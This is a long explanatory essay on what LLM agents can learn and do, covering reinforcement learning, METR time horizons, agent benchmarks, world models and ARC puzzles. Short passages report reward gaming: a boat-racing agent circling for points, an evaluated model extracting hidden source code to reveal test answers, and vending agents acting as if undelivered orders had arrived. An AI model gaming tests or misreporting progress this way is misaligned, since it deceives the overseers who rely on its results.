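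The RL-trained model had still learned something about which token to choose where the two models disagreed. When the researchers used the base model's most likely token at those points instead, after the same opening, accuracy reached only 14.7 percent. Each borrowed token also changes what the base model writes next, and the answers became almost twice as long. Knowing when to check something is a skill, even if the check takes only a few words. In one example, the RL-trained model checked whether two groups of solutions overlapped, which the base model had failed to do.

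The experiment also supports the finding that RL narrows what a model tries. With 256 attempts, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5 percent of the problems, compared with 61.4 percent for the RL-trained model alone.

### Combining old skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that RL can teach an LLM a new skill by combining old ones. They first used next-token prediction to teach an LLM what each function in a set does to a string of letters. For example, one function might reverse the string and another might double each letter. They then used RL to reward the model for working out the result of applying one function after another. Applying these two functions to "ab" gives "bbaa".

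The model learned to handle combinations it had never practised, including chains of more than two functions. This ability also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic skills. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results. In a post about the work, Yuan and colleagues argue that studies like Yue's found no new skills because they used tasks the base model could already do fairly well.

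What the model practises during RL seems to matter a great deal. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, RL on single functions didn't teach the model to combine them. Similarly, in *OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematical problem solving, models trained with RL on two separate skills often scored above 69 percent on each but nearly always failed when a problem required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but practising the skills separately may not be enough for the combined task. The shipping company's assistant might therefore need practice on whole jobs, from taking a booking to checking customs rules and issuing the invoice.

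Combining known skills is different from inventing a new approach. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained some models to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, others by working backwards, and others by working either way at random. During RL, the models that knew both methods learned which one suited each type of puzzle. The models that knew only one got better at longer puzzles but then stalled at about 50 or 60 percent and didn't discover the other method.

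In programming, *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found that models could go from almost no success to solving variations and combinations of the tasks they had practised. Their success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively different solution, as it mostly did for the models in *OMEGA*. RL can therefore produce behaviour that the base model would almost never have produced, but these experiments give little sign that it produces methods unrelated to what the model already knew.

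New abilities are harder to distinguish from more reliable old ones when tasks are long. Suppose that fixing a fault in the billing system takes 20 steps, and the assistant gets each step right half the time. It would complete the job about once in a million attempts. If RL raised its success rate on each step to 95 percent, it would complete the job 36 percent of the time. No single step would be new, but the assistant could do a job it previously couldn't. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that RL builds complex new abilities out of smaller tasks the model can already solve.

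### Getting past tasks the model never solves

RL needs some successes to learn from, so developers often use other training to produce the first ones. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tested this on chains of four string functions. With RL alone, a model stayed below 3 percent accuracy even after training on 80 million tokens. A model that first had supervised training on combining functions began RL at about 40 percent and reached about 50 percent, with half as many tokens in total.

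Cai and colleagues tried something similar with mathematics. They gave each of five models 256 attempts at every training problem and picked 20 problems that the model could barely solve or couldn't quite solve. A teacher model wrote worked solutions to these problems, and the researchers fine-tuned the original model on the solutions before using ordinary RL. They did this three times, choosing new problems as the model improved.

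On average, RL alone lowered the share of test problems the models could solve in 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points, while the new method raised it by 9.8 points. The base models had failed on 538 problems in total (counting a problem once for each model that failed on it). After training, the models could solve 226 of these but failed on 38 they had previously solved, so total failures fell by 188.

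These results don't show that trial and error can create new skills by itself, because the worked solutions came from another model. The base scores are also suspiciously low. One of the models, which DeepSeek had already trained to reason at length, got none of the 2024 AIME problems right with a single attempt, far below DeepSeek's own results for it. The test settings may have lowered the base models' scores, in which case some of the gain might come from adapting to those settings.

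The same study also found evidence against a strict limit on ordinary RL. RL without a teacher raised the share of 2025 AIME problems that Qwen3-8B solved within 256 attempts from 12.2 to 36.7 percent. Mingjie Liu and colleagues also reported in 2025 that longer, carefully controlled RL can expand what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues' finding therefore seems to hold for many training runs, but not for all RL.

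Nearly all these studies used small open models and much less RL than the largest AI companies can afford. Those companies don't usually release their base models, so outsiders can't compare GPT-6 Astra, for example, with the version before RL. RL may have taught it things that a 7-billion-weight model would never learn, but the published experiments can't show whether it did.

### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

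David Silver led DeepMind's RL research and helped create AlphaZero. In April 2025, he and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, published a paper calling for an "Era of Experience". According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, they want AI to move away from training on human knowledge. The agents they propose would learn from the consequences of their own actions and keep adapting for months or years.

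Silver thinks LLMs are fundamentally limited because their knowledge comes from people. Human data is also finite, while an agent can keep generating experience, which can become more advanced as the agent improves. Silver and Sutton predict that experience will eventually far outpace the human data used today, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*. Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária* reports that Silver, in an interview with WIRED, compared human data to a fossil fuel that had provided a shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable source.

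Silver left Google DeepMind to pursue this idea at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence, in London. It raised more than $1 billion in April 2026, when the publication Transformer reported that it had no product and probably wouldn't have one for some time. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that the company chose Google Cloud in June to supply its computing power. Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that by September it was valued at $5 billion and had added six "cofounders", some of them from Google DeepMind. Investors clearly take Silver seriously, but the company has not yet shown that methods from board games can produce general intelligence.

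AlphaZero is good evidence that learning without human examples can work, but much weaker evidence that the same approach would work for running a business, because AlphaZero's games had exact rules and a clear winner. Transformer notes that chess tricks wouldn't automatically transfer to protein folding, although the way of learning them might. Silver's plan depends on the way of learning being transferable.

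### Rewards for open-ended work

At the shipping company, nobody can say exactly what counts as winning. A programmer who redesigns the billing system might make it faster but harder to maintain, and the damage might not show for a year. By then, it would be hard to tell which of her thousands of decisions had caused it. The company also can't run eight copies of itself for a year and reward the best one. Simulations would cost less, but someone would have to build one that modeled customers, colleagues and changing regulations accurately enough.

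A simple reward can also lead an agent to do the wrong thing. Early in its history, OpenAI trained agents to play a boat-racing game in which players earned points by hitting targets along the course. The agents drove in circles collecting points and ignored the race. If the shipping company rewarded its assistant for reducing billing complaints, the assistant might hide the complaint form.

Silver and Sutton propose basing rewards on measurable effects in the world and letting people adjust which effects count. An agent helping someone get fit, for example, could learn from their heart rate and sleep. This would give agents far more to learn from than answers marked only right or wrong. But people would still have to notice when the measurements stopped matching what they wanted, which would get harder as the agent found strategies they didn't understand. Adam Marblestone told Transformer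 that LLMs may be safer than systems trained entirely on their own experience, because they absorb something close to ordinary human values from text.

### Exploring with the help of human knowledge

Human data also makes it possible for an LLM to get its first rewards. A Go player has at most 361 points on which to place a stone. An LLM with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token answers, nearly all of them nonsense. If it started RL with random weights, it would practically never write a working invoice function, so it would get no rewards to learn from. Pretraining on human data makes most of the nonsense unlikely before RL begins.

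Yue and colleagues call this prior knowledge a "double-edged sword". It leads the model to sensible answers but also keeps it close to the kinds of answers people have already written. Very different answers are likely to be wrong, and RL then makes them even less probable. Yue and colleagues suggest better methods of exploration, and agents that act repeatedly and get feedback along the way instead of a single score at the end. These proposals are close to what Silver and Sutton want but don't require giving up pretraining.

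AlphaProof, another DeepMind system that Silver worked on, combined human knowledge with learning from experience. It started with a pretrained language model and used AlphaZero's method to practise writing proofs, which a program checked line by line. In 2024, it helped DeepMind reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Because AlphaProof had a perfect checker for its proofs, it doesn't solve the problem of open-ended rewards, but it does show that the two approaches can work well together.

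People also combine learning from what others have written with learning by trial and error. The programmer at the shipping company read the manual before she broke a test booking, so a human-like learner wouldn't have to start from nothing as AlphaZero did. But she can practise on the company's own system and learn from the results, whereas an LLM's RL normally ends before the company can use it.

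## How well can LLMs act in digital and physical environments?

At the shipping company, the assistant has to work on live systems, where each command changes what it should do next. Developers use the term "agent" for an LLM that chooses its own steps towards a goal in this way.

### What the harness does and what the model does

Suppose a customer complains that the company billed her twice for one container. The agent might handle the complaint as follows:

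1. The harness puts the complaint, the company's instructions and a list of tools in the context window.
2. The model writes a tool call, which is a short structured command. This one asks for every invoice with the customer's booking number.
3. The harness runs the command and adds the result to the window. There are two invoices, issued a minute apart.
4. The model reads the result and chooses another call. It might open the billing code to see what happens when someone presses the payment button twice.
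5. The cycle repeats until the model declares the job finished or the harness reaches a limit on time, money or tool calls.

If the agent operates a computer through its screen, it sees screenshots, and its tool calls are clicks and keystrokes.

Much of an agent's apparent persistence comes from the harness, the software that runs the model. It keeps the goal in the model's context window, summarises old steps when the window fills up, loads notes from earlier sessions and prompts the model to try again when a test fails. A new programmer does most of this herself. She remembers a similar complaint from last month, asks a colleague about it, and decides without being told that the button needs fixing as well as the invoice.

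The abilities to choose a sensible next step, notice that a result looks wrong and know what to write in the notes depend on the model's weights, not the harness. The programmer's judgement improves as she handles more complaints. The agent can have better notes by its hundredth complaint, but its weights are the same as they were for the first.

You can separate the effects of the model and the harness by changing one and keeping the other fixed. VentureBeat did a little of both in a small test in November 2026, described in *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* on the Romanian technology site Playtech. The testers planted five kinds of fault in a real program of about 8,400 lines and gave each of four models three attempts at each fault, with up to 70 tool calls per attempt. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 10 of its 15 attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 passed nine, and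 two cheaper models passed five and four. Raising the limit to 100 calls took Opus from nine to ten. The choice of model mattered more than the extra calls here, but fifteen attempts per model is a very small sample, and the harness made a much bigger difference on ARC-AGI-3. None of the four models solved the hardest problem, in which two faults hid each other.

### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

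METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, developed the best-known measure of how difficult the tasks agents can complete are. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is the time a person needs for tasks that an agent has a 50 percent chance of completing. Agents are usually several times faster than a person on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may work for less than two hours.

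According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent then attempts each one six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50 percent horizon.

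An agent's time horizon is much shorter when it has to be more reliable. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* (The Decoder) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent reliability but only 27 minutes at 80 percent. If the success rate follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, those two figures imply a horizon of about seven seconds at 99 percent reliability.

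The seven-second figure is only illustrative. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones. But the calculation shows how little the shipping company can learn from a 50 percent horizon about whether it can leave an agent unsupervised.

Length is also only part of what makes a task hard. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a model in 2025 in which an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. The 80 percent horizon would then be about a third (ln 0.8/ln 0.5) of the 50 percent horizon. For Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, more than three times the actual figure. Some tasks must therefore be much harder for an agent than others of the same length. METR's results for GPT-5 fit this explanation. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about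 a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR doesn't treat a series of short, separate tasks as one long task, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task might be debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals another problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. The programmer's work on the billing module and the hidden faults in VentureBeat's test are closer to this kind of task than to the mathematics problems.

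The horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR's original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

Part of the growth may come from better harnesses. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that tools such as code interpreters and automatic checks probably account for much of the recent gains. METR chooses a harness to suit each model, so it measures the two together. This is the right way to measure what an agent can do, but it makes the trend weaker evidence about what larger models can do by themselves.

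### Why METR distrusts its longest estimates

METR warns that time horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it used until autumn 2026. To estimate an agent's horizon, METR needs both tasks that the agent usually completes and tasks that it usually fails, but the best agents had started to complete some of the hardest ones. Cotra, who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the set had few very long tasks, and that the times people would need for them were more often guesses. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours therefore ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Her colleague David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy."

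Agents can also break the rules. METR (2026) found more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted such runs. A person who found the answers to a test might cheat too, but a programmer at the shipping company would normally understand that the company needs the invoices to work, not just the test to pass.

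METR replaced its chart in November 2026 with one based on longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This account is second-hand, but it fits the earlier trend. The title of METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), suggests that measurement is still difficult with the new tasks.

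The same update included tests of work that depends on judgement. Models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. RL with verifiable rewards can't easily train models for either task, because no program can check the answers. So far, models that can complete a week of checkable work still lack the judgement that people who can do such work usually have.

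### From test tasks to real jobs

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can mark them. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out other differences from real work, which METR acknowledges. The original tasks never involved interacting with other agents and seldom required careful use of a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely had serious consequences. At the shipping company, one wrong refund could cost more than an agent saves in a month.

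METR's human times also come from skilled people who have never seen the code before, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. A programmer who has maintained that code for a year might need 20 minutes.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November update on the company's own agents, reports that they completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves in October, up from 23 percent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success rates varied by the kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

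These figures put OpenAI's 50 percent horizon on real research at around two or three hours, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap at 80 percent reliability. He estimates that agents manage tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and calculates that extrapolations of METR's trend are 33 and 41 times too high, respectively.

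The comparison is less damaging to such charts than it looks, although Naam concludes that they are badly misleading about real work. He notes that an expert who knows the field may be up to ten times faster than the people METR times. That alone could account for most of the gap at 50 percent, and would reduce the gap at 80 percent to a factor of three or four. The rest is probably due to messier tasks, since METR found that agents do worse on these and score substantially lower when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

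But the expert's tenfold advantage matters for the comparison with a human-like learner, because she was once a newcomer and got faster by working there. An agent can match a newcomer on a week-long task and still be far behind what that newcomer can do with experience.

Other tests of realistic work give very different scores, partly because they count success differently:

- OSWorld, a test of computer use from 2024, has 369 short tasks in ordinary programs such as browsers and spreadsheets, and a program checks whether the computer ends up in the right state. People completed about 72 percent of them, and the best model at the time completed 12 percent. OpenAI reported 75 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.
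- The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, uses 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human reviewers accepted only 2.5 percent of the best agent's projects. That result is a year older than GPT-6 Astra, so it is best treated as a starting point.
- The research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx in November 2026. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model completed 12 percent of its assignments. In one of them, the model has to search about 2,000 files for the facts of a private equity deal. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.
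- On OpenAI's own test of everyday tasks, such as planning meals and filling in online forms, GPT-6 Astra scored 80 percent, up from 49.3 percent for GPT-5.2 (in Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*).

These scores don't show that agents are nearly seven times better at errands than at the professional work in GDPx. Users wrote checklists for OpenAI's everyday tasks, and a score of 93.1 percent for finding a kindergarten suggests partial credit for a mostly correct answer. Partial scores are useful for tracking progress, but a company that wants to hand over a whole task needs all of it done correctly. An analyst who finds nine of ten relevant files has failed at the job if the missing one contains the reason to call off the deal. GDPx's score is also lower than it might be because safety filters blocked some models' work in fields such as biology.

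Epoch AI, a research institute, tested six models on real tasks from its own work and judged whether it would accept the results from an employee. None met this standard, including the two models with the highest scores on the institute's index of general AI capabilities (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

Running a business requires an agent to stay on course for much longer. The company Andon Labs tests this by having agents stock and manage a simulated vending machine. In its first published results, from February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned $500 into an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But every model failed in some runs, losing track of orders or acting as if deliveries had arrived when they hadn't. In one run, Claude treated the business as closed and tried to report its continuing $2 daily fee to the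 FBI. Newer models do better. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 ended a simulated year on a harder version of the test with about $8,000, though managing a vending machine is still far simpler than building Byrnes's billion-dollar company.

### Do agents improve as they work?

The vending machine failures had no clear connection with when the context window filled up, so running out of memory doesn't seem to have caused them. An agent can have all its earlier steps in its context and still fail to learn from them. Testing whether an agent learns on the job requires measuring whether its work improves over time.

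METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a person are equally good value, based on how much each must spend on labour and computing to get the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first results, which come from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had made 82 improvements, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two minutes. METR estimated that each further 1 percent improvement took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work.

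Six models started from a version that people had already optimised heavily, and could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved the speed by about 1 and 1.5 percent respectively. The highest expenditure horizon, the budget above which people were better value, was $3,300.

The agents fell behind people as the budget grew, which suggests they learned less from their failed experiments. The volunteers said they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, which is also how they found out what might. The agents seem instead to have run out of the ideas they started with. But this evidence is indirect, because METR is very uncertain about how much the human work cost, and contestants had already made the easy improvements. The project's maintainer thought that about 70 percent of the agents' ideas could in principle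 be added to it, though many weren't very original.

Agents improve over repeated tasks when they can reuse a method. In the 2024 paper *Agent Workflow Memory*, Zora Wang and colleagues had an LLM carry out tasks on simulated websites, such as finding a place on a map or editing an online shop's records. After a task that seemed to have gone well, the LLM wrote down a general version of the routine, which it could then use as a step in a longer one. It completed 35.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 23.5 percent for a similar agent without this memory. On the map website, most of the gain came within the first 40 or so tasks.

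Mirac Suzgun and colleagues found a larger effect in *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025), where they tested GPT-4o on a series of puzzles in which the player must make 24 out of four numbers. It solved about 10 percent of them without notes and 99 percent with notes. The score rose because GPT-4o discovered that a short Python program could try every combination, then saved the program and reused it.

These agents improved on the job while their weights stayed fixed. That would help the shipping company, because an agent that writes down how to trace a double billing will handle the next one faster. However, the puzzle player improved because one trick solved every puzzle, and then it had nothing left to learn. The website agent did build some routines out of simpler ones, which is closer to how the programmer uses what she learned about bookings to understand billing. Neither experiment ran long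 enough to show whether an agent can keep building this way for months. Both used models that are now old, and a stronger model would probably write better notes.

### Prediction and world models

An agent often doesn't need to predict what its commands will do, because it can try them and undo them. For example, it can change billing code in a test copy, see what breaks and reverse the change. It can't take back a payment that has left the bank or a container that is already on a ship. Before actions like these, it needs a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, especially in response to an action.

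LLMs learn to predict text, and some researchers think this forces them to build a model of whatever produced the text. The best-known evidence comes from Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style transformer on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly, even when trained without nearly a quarter of the possible games, so it couldn't have relied on memory alone.

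The researchers then trained a second, small network to infer the positions of the discs from the transformer's activations, and it was right about 98 percent of the time. When they changed the activations to represent a different board, the transformer predicted moves that were legal on the new board, so it was using this internal board to make its predictions.

In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a much less encouraging result with a transformer trained on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi trips. The model chose legal turns almost every time, but the street map they reconstructed from its choices had many streets that don't exist, some of them passing over others. According to *Transformer*, the evidence on whether world models emerge from next-token prediction is mixed.

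The faulty map led to errors when the model had to take detours. When the researchers closed 1 percent of the streets, its share of valid routes fell from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent. Training on random journeys instead of the shortest routes made the model better at detours. The Othello results also depended on the training data. By the researchers' stricter tests, a model trained on random legal games had a nearly correct internal model of the game, while one trained on tournament games did not. Random games include odd positions that good players avoid, so training on them pushes the model to represent those positions correctly too.

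A model can predict turns well even when its map is wrong. Suppose two junctions both allow a left turn and a right turn. A model that confuses them will still predict a legal turn at either one, so training does little to separate them. The mistake shows up several turns later, when the model predicts a turn onto a street that isn't there. Next-token training penalises that later error, but only slightly if few journeys in the data go that way.

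In 2025, Vafa and another group of colleagues looked for the same problem in physics. They trained a transformer with about 100 million weights on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet. This should have been easy if the model had learned Newton's law of gravity, in which the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them. But its predictions were poor, and the formulas that best described them were nonsensical and changed from one set of solar systems to another.

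A circular orbit shows how this can happen. If a planet covers the same angle ω around its sun in every time step, then

xₜ₊₁ = 2cos(ω) xₜ − xₜ₋₁

where x is either coordinate of its position relative to the sun. For a planet that makes a quarter turn per step, cos(ω) is zero, so its next position is exactly opposite its previous one. The formula is perfectly accurate and contains no masses or forces. A model that used it could get ω from the planet's earlier positions, but would have no idea what would happen if the sun became twice as heavy. Planning often requires an answer to exactly this kind of question, about something the planner might change.

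These experiments show that accurate prediction doesn't establish that a model understands what it predicts. They don't show that large LLMs lack world models, because the transformers were small and each had trained on only one kind of sequence. Large LLMs have also trained on maps, physics textbooks and accounts of people changing things and seeing what happened. Vafa and colleagues did give three leading LLMs of 2025 some of the forces from the orbit problem and ask for the rest. The LLMs didn't recover the law of gravity either, although it must have appeared many times in their training data. Newer models might recover it, and nobody has published a similarly thorough check of what the largest ones have learned about, for example, billing systems.

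A harness can also supply an external world model. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reviews a 2025 study in which LLMs had to solve planning problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of stops or fitting the most into a sack with a weight limit. The accuracy of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 fell quickly as the problems got bigger, and a simple rule that always took the best-looking next option did as well as or better than most of the LLMs. GPT-4o did best when it turned the problem into a program and gave it to specialised software. An agent at the shipping company could plan how to load a ship this way, as long as someone has written software that represents the ship correctly. Customers' reactions to a new cancellation fee seem harder to represent in software.

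### Controlling robots

A robot that acts on a poor prediction can cause permanent damage, such as breaking a glass. Robots also need skills that are hard to describe in text, such as how hard to grip a wet plate. Developers have used LLMs to control robots in two main ways.

One way to use an LLM in a robot is to let it choose among skills the robot already has, such as driving to a place or picking up an object. The agent loop stays the same, with cameras supplying the observations. Andon Labs tested this in October 2025 with Butter-Bench, in which an LLM directs a robot vacuum cleaner through office errands, such as bringing someone the butter. The best model completed 40 percent of the tasks, while people averaged 95 percent. Both controlled the same robot, so the difference came from decisions such as where to go and when to wait.

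The other way is to train the model to produce the movements itself. Google DeepMind built RT-2, from 2023, by taking a model pretrained on images and text from the web and training it further on recordings of robot arms. RT-2 represented each small arm movement as a string of tokens, so it could output movements just as it output words. Researchers call this a vision-language-action model. In tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, RT-2 succeeded 62 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for an earlier model trained on robot data without the web pretraining. Knowledge from text and pictures helps a robot with tasks such as recognising a toy dinosaur that never appeared in its recordings. But RT-2 didn't gain new kinds of movement from the web, and could only apply those in the robot data to new situations.

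Robot training data is scarce because somebody has to operate a robot to produce it. Some developers therefore want robots to learn from video or in simulated worlds, such as those generated by Google's Genie 3. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which isn't an LLM, has controlled a robot arm that moved unfamiliar objects.

Robots can also generate data by practising. In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence described a vision-language-action model called π\*0.6, which learned from a robot's own attempts at jobs such as making espresso and folding laundry. People took over to correct the robot when it made mistakes, and RL then made the actions that led to success more likely. On the hardest jobs, this training more than doubled how much the robot got done in an hour and roughly halved its failures.

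This training updates the model's weights from experience, whereas the shipping company's assistant never updates its weights that way. Byrnes's test with an unfamiliar robot is still much harder. Physical Intelligence's engineers chose the jobs, collected the attempts and retrained the model between rounds of practice, while a person learning to control an unfamiliar robot does all of that while operating it.

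## Can LLMs solve problems unlike those they were trained on?

An unfamiliar robot is hard to control partly because no stored method quite fits it. LLMs face the same difficulty with puzzles, code and mathematics, where researchers can test their performance more cheaply. How well they do depends a lot on what counts as "unlike" the problems they were trained on.

### Three kinds of novelty

A problem can be new to a system in at least three ways:

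- **New instance.** The shipping company's assistant has to invoice a customer at a port it has never billed before. The names and numbers are new, but the method is the same as always.
- **New combination.** A billing fault appears only when a customer pays in two currencies on the night the clocks change. Programmers know how to handle currencies and clock changes, but may never have had to deal with both at once.
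- **New concept.** Nothing anyone knows solves the problem, and somebody has to come up with a new idea, as people once did with zero and with entropy.

LLMs can do worse even on new instances of a familiar task if those instances come from an unfamiliar source. Lappin reviews research on whether LLMs can tell if one sentence follows from another, such as whether "some men are playing a sport" follows from a description of men playing soccer. LLMs do well on test sentences that resemble their training examples, but their scores drop quickly on sentences from other sources. He takes this as a sign of powerful pattern recognition rather than deeper reasoning. The models in his review are older than GPT-6 Astra.

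The difference between a new combination and a new concept is not clear-cut. You could reasonably call the standard shipping container either one. It combined a steel box, a crane and a lorry, all of which already existed, but it also gave ports a new way of thinking about cargo.

Another problem with LLMs is that nobody outside the company knows what was in the trillions of tokens the model trained on. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects these problems, replied that GPT-5 had only found existing papers he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Even Bloom, who knew the subject well, had thought those problems were unsolved.

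In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presented AI-generated results on long-standing problems. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although the proofs themselves were new.

Mathematicians also build on what they have read, so finding the sources of the ideas in an LLM's proof doesn't show that the LLM works differently from a person. But those sources make it hard to say that the LLM has come up with a new concept. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring how quickly a system learns something it can't have seen before, or by giving it questions that nobody has answered.

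### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet took the first approach in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task says little about intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough built-in knowledge or enough training data. A chess program may beat every human player and be unable to learn draughts. Chollet instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. In simplified form, his measure is the average over many tasks of

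v × G / (P + E)

where v is the value of reaching a given level of skill at the task, and G is how far the task differs from what the system has practised. P is the relevant knowledge the system had at the start (its priors), and E is the relevant information it gained from experience.

Suppose two systems learn to price bookings under a new tariff and become equally accurate. One began with 2 units of relevant knowledge and needed 3 more from practice, so P + E is 5. The other began with 40 and needed 10 more, so P + E is 50. If v and G are the same for both, the first system is ten times as intelligent on this task by Chollet's measure. Chollet defines these quantities using the length of the shortest program that would produce the information. Nobody can calculate that length exactly, so any practical test has to approximate it.

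An LLM's score on Chollet's measure of learning efficiency depends on whether pretraining is counted. Counting it as prior knowledge or experience greatly lowers the model's score, because there is so much of it. If a test counts only the experience the model needs after it meets the new task, the model may seem very efficient. Chollet also wanted test problems to be new to both the system and its developers, since developers can otherwise build in the solution themselves. Outsiders can't check this when the training data is secret.

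### An ARC puzzle

Chollet's paper came with a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Here is a pair from one of the easier puzzles, with dots for black squares, G for green and Y for yellow:

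```
Input           Output
. . . . . .     . . . . . .
. . G . . .     . . G . . .
. G . G . .     . G Y G . .
. . G . G .     . . G Y G .
. . . G . .     . . . G . .
. . . . . .     . . . . . .
```

A solver might reason as follows:

1. Two black squares turned yellow and nothing else changed.
2. Perhaps black squares next to green ones turn yellow. That can't be right, because many black squares around the outside also touch green and stayed black.
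3. Perhaps a black square turns yellow if it has green on all four sides. This fits the pair above, but in other pairs whole areas turn yellow, including squares in the middle that touch no green at all.
4. Perhaps a black square turns yellow if green squares cut it off from the edge of the grid. This fits every pair, and explains why shapes with a gap in their outline stay black inside.

The solver then colours in the enclosed areas of the new grid. The rule combines two familiar ideas, being enclosed and changing colour, in a new way. Chollet restricted the puzzles to what psychologists call core knowledge, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, which people have from early childhood. This keeps P small and similar for everyone, and showing only a few pairs keeps E small. The restriction to core knowledge also means that ARC doesn't require new concepts, as entropy once was.

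*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) explains that ARC-AGI-2 made the puzzles harder by requiring several steps, each depending on the result of the one before. LLMs caught up quickly, and by summer 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was scoring above 90 percent on both the original and the harder puzzles, according to Alberto's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

### Games without instructions

The first two ARC-AGI sets give the solver all the information at the start, but in ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the solver has to find it. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), an AI agent sees one or more grids of 64 by 64 coloured squares, the state of the game, its progress through the levels, and a list of available actions such as moving, clicking or undoing. Nobody tells it what the objects are, what the actions do or how to complete a level.

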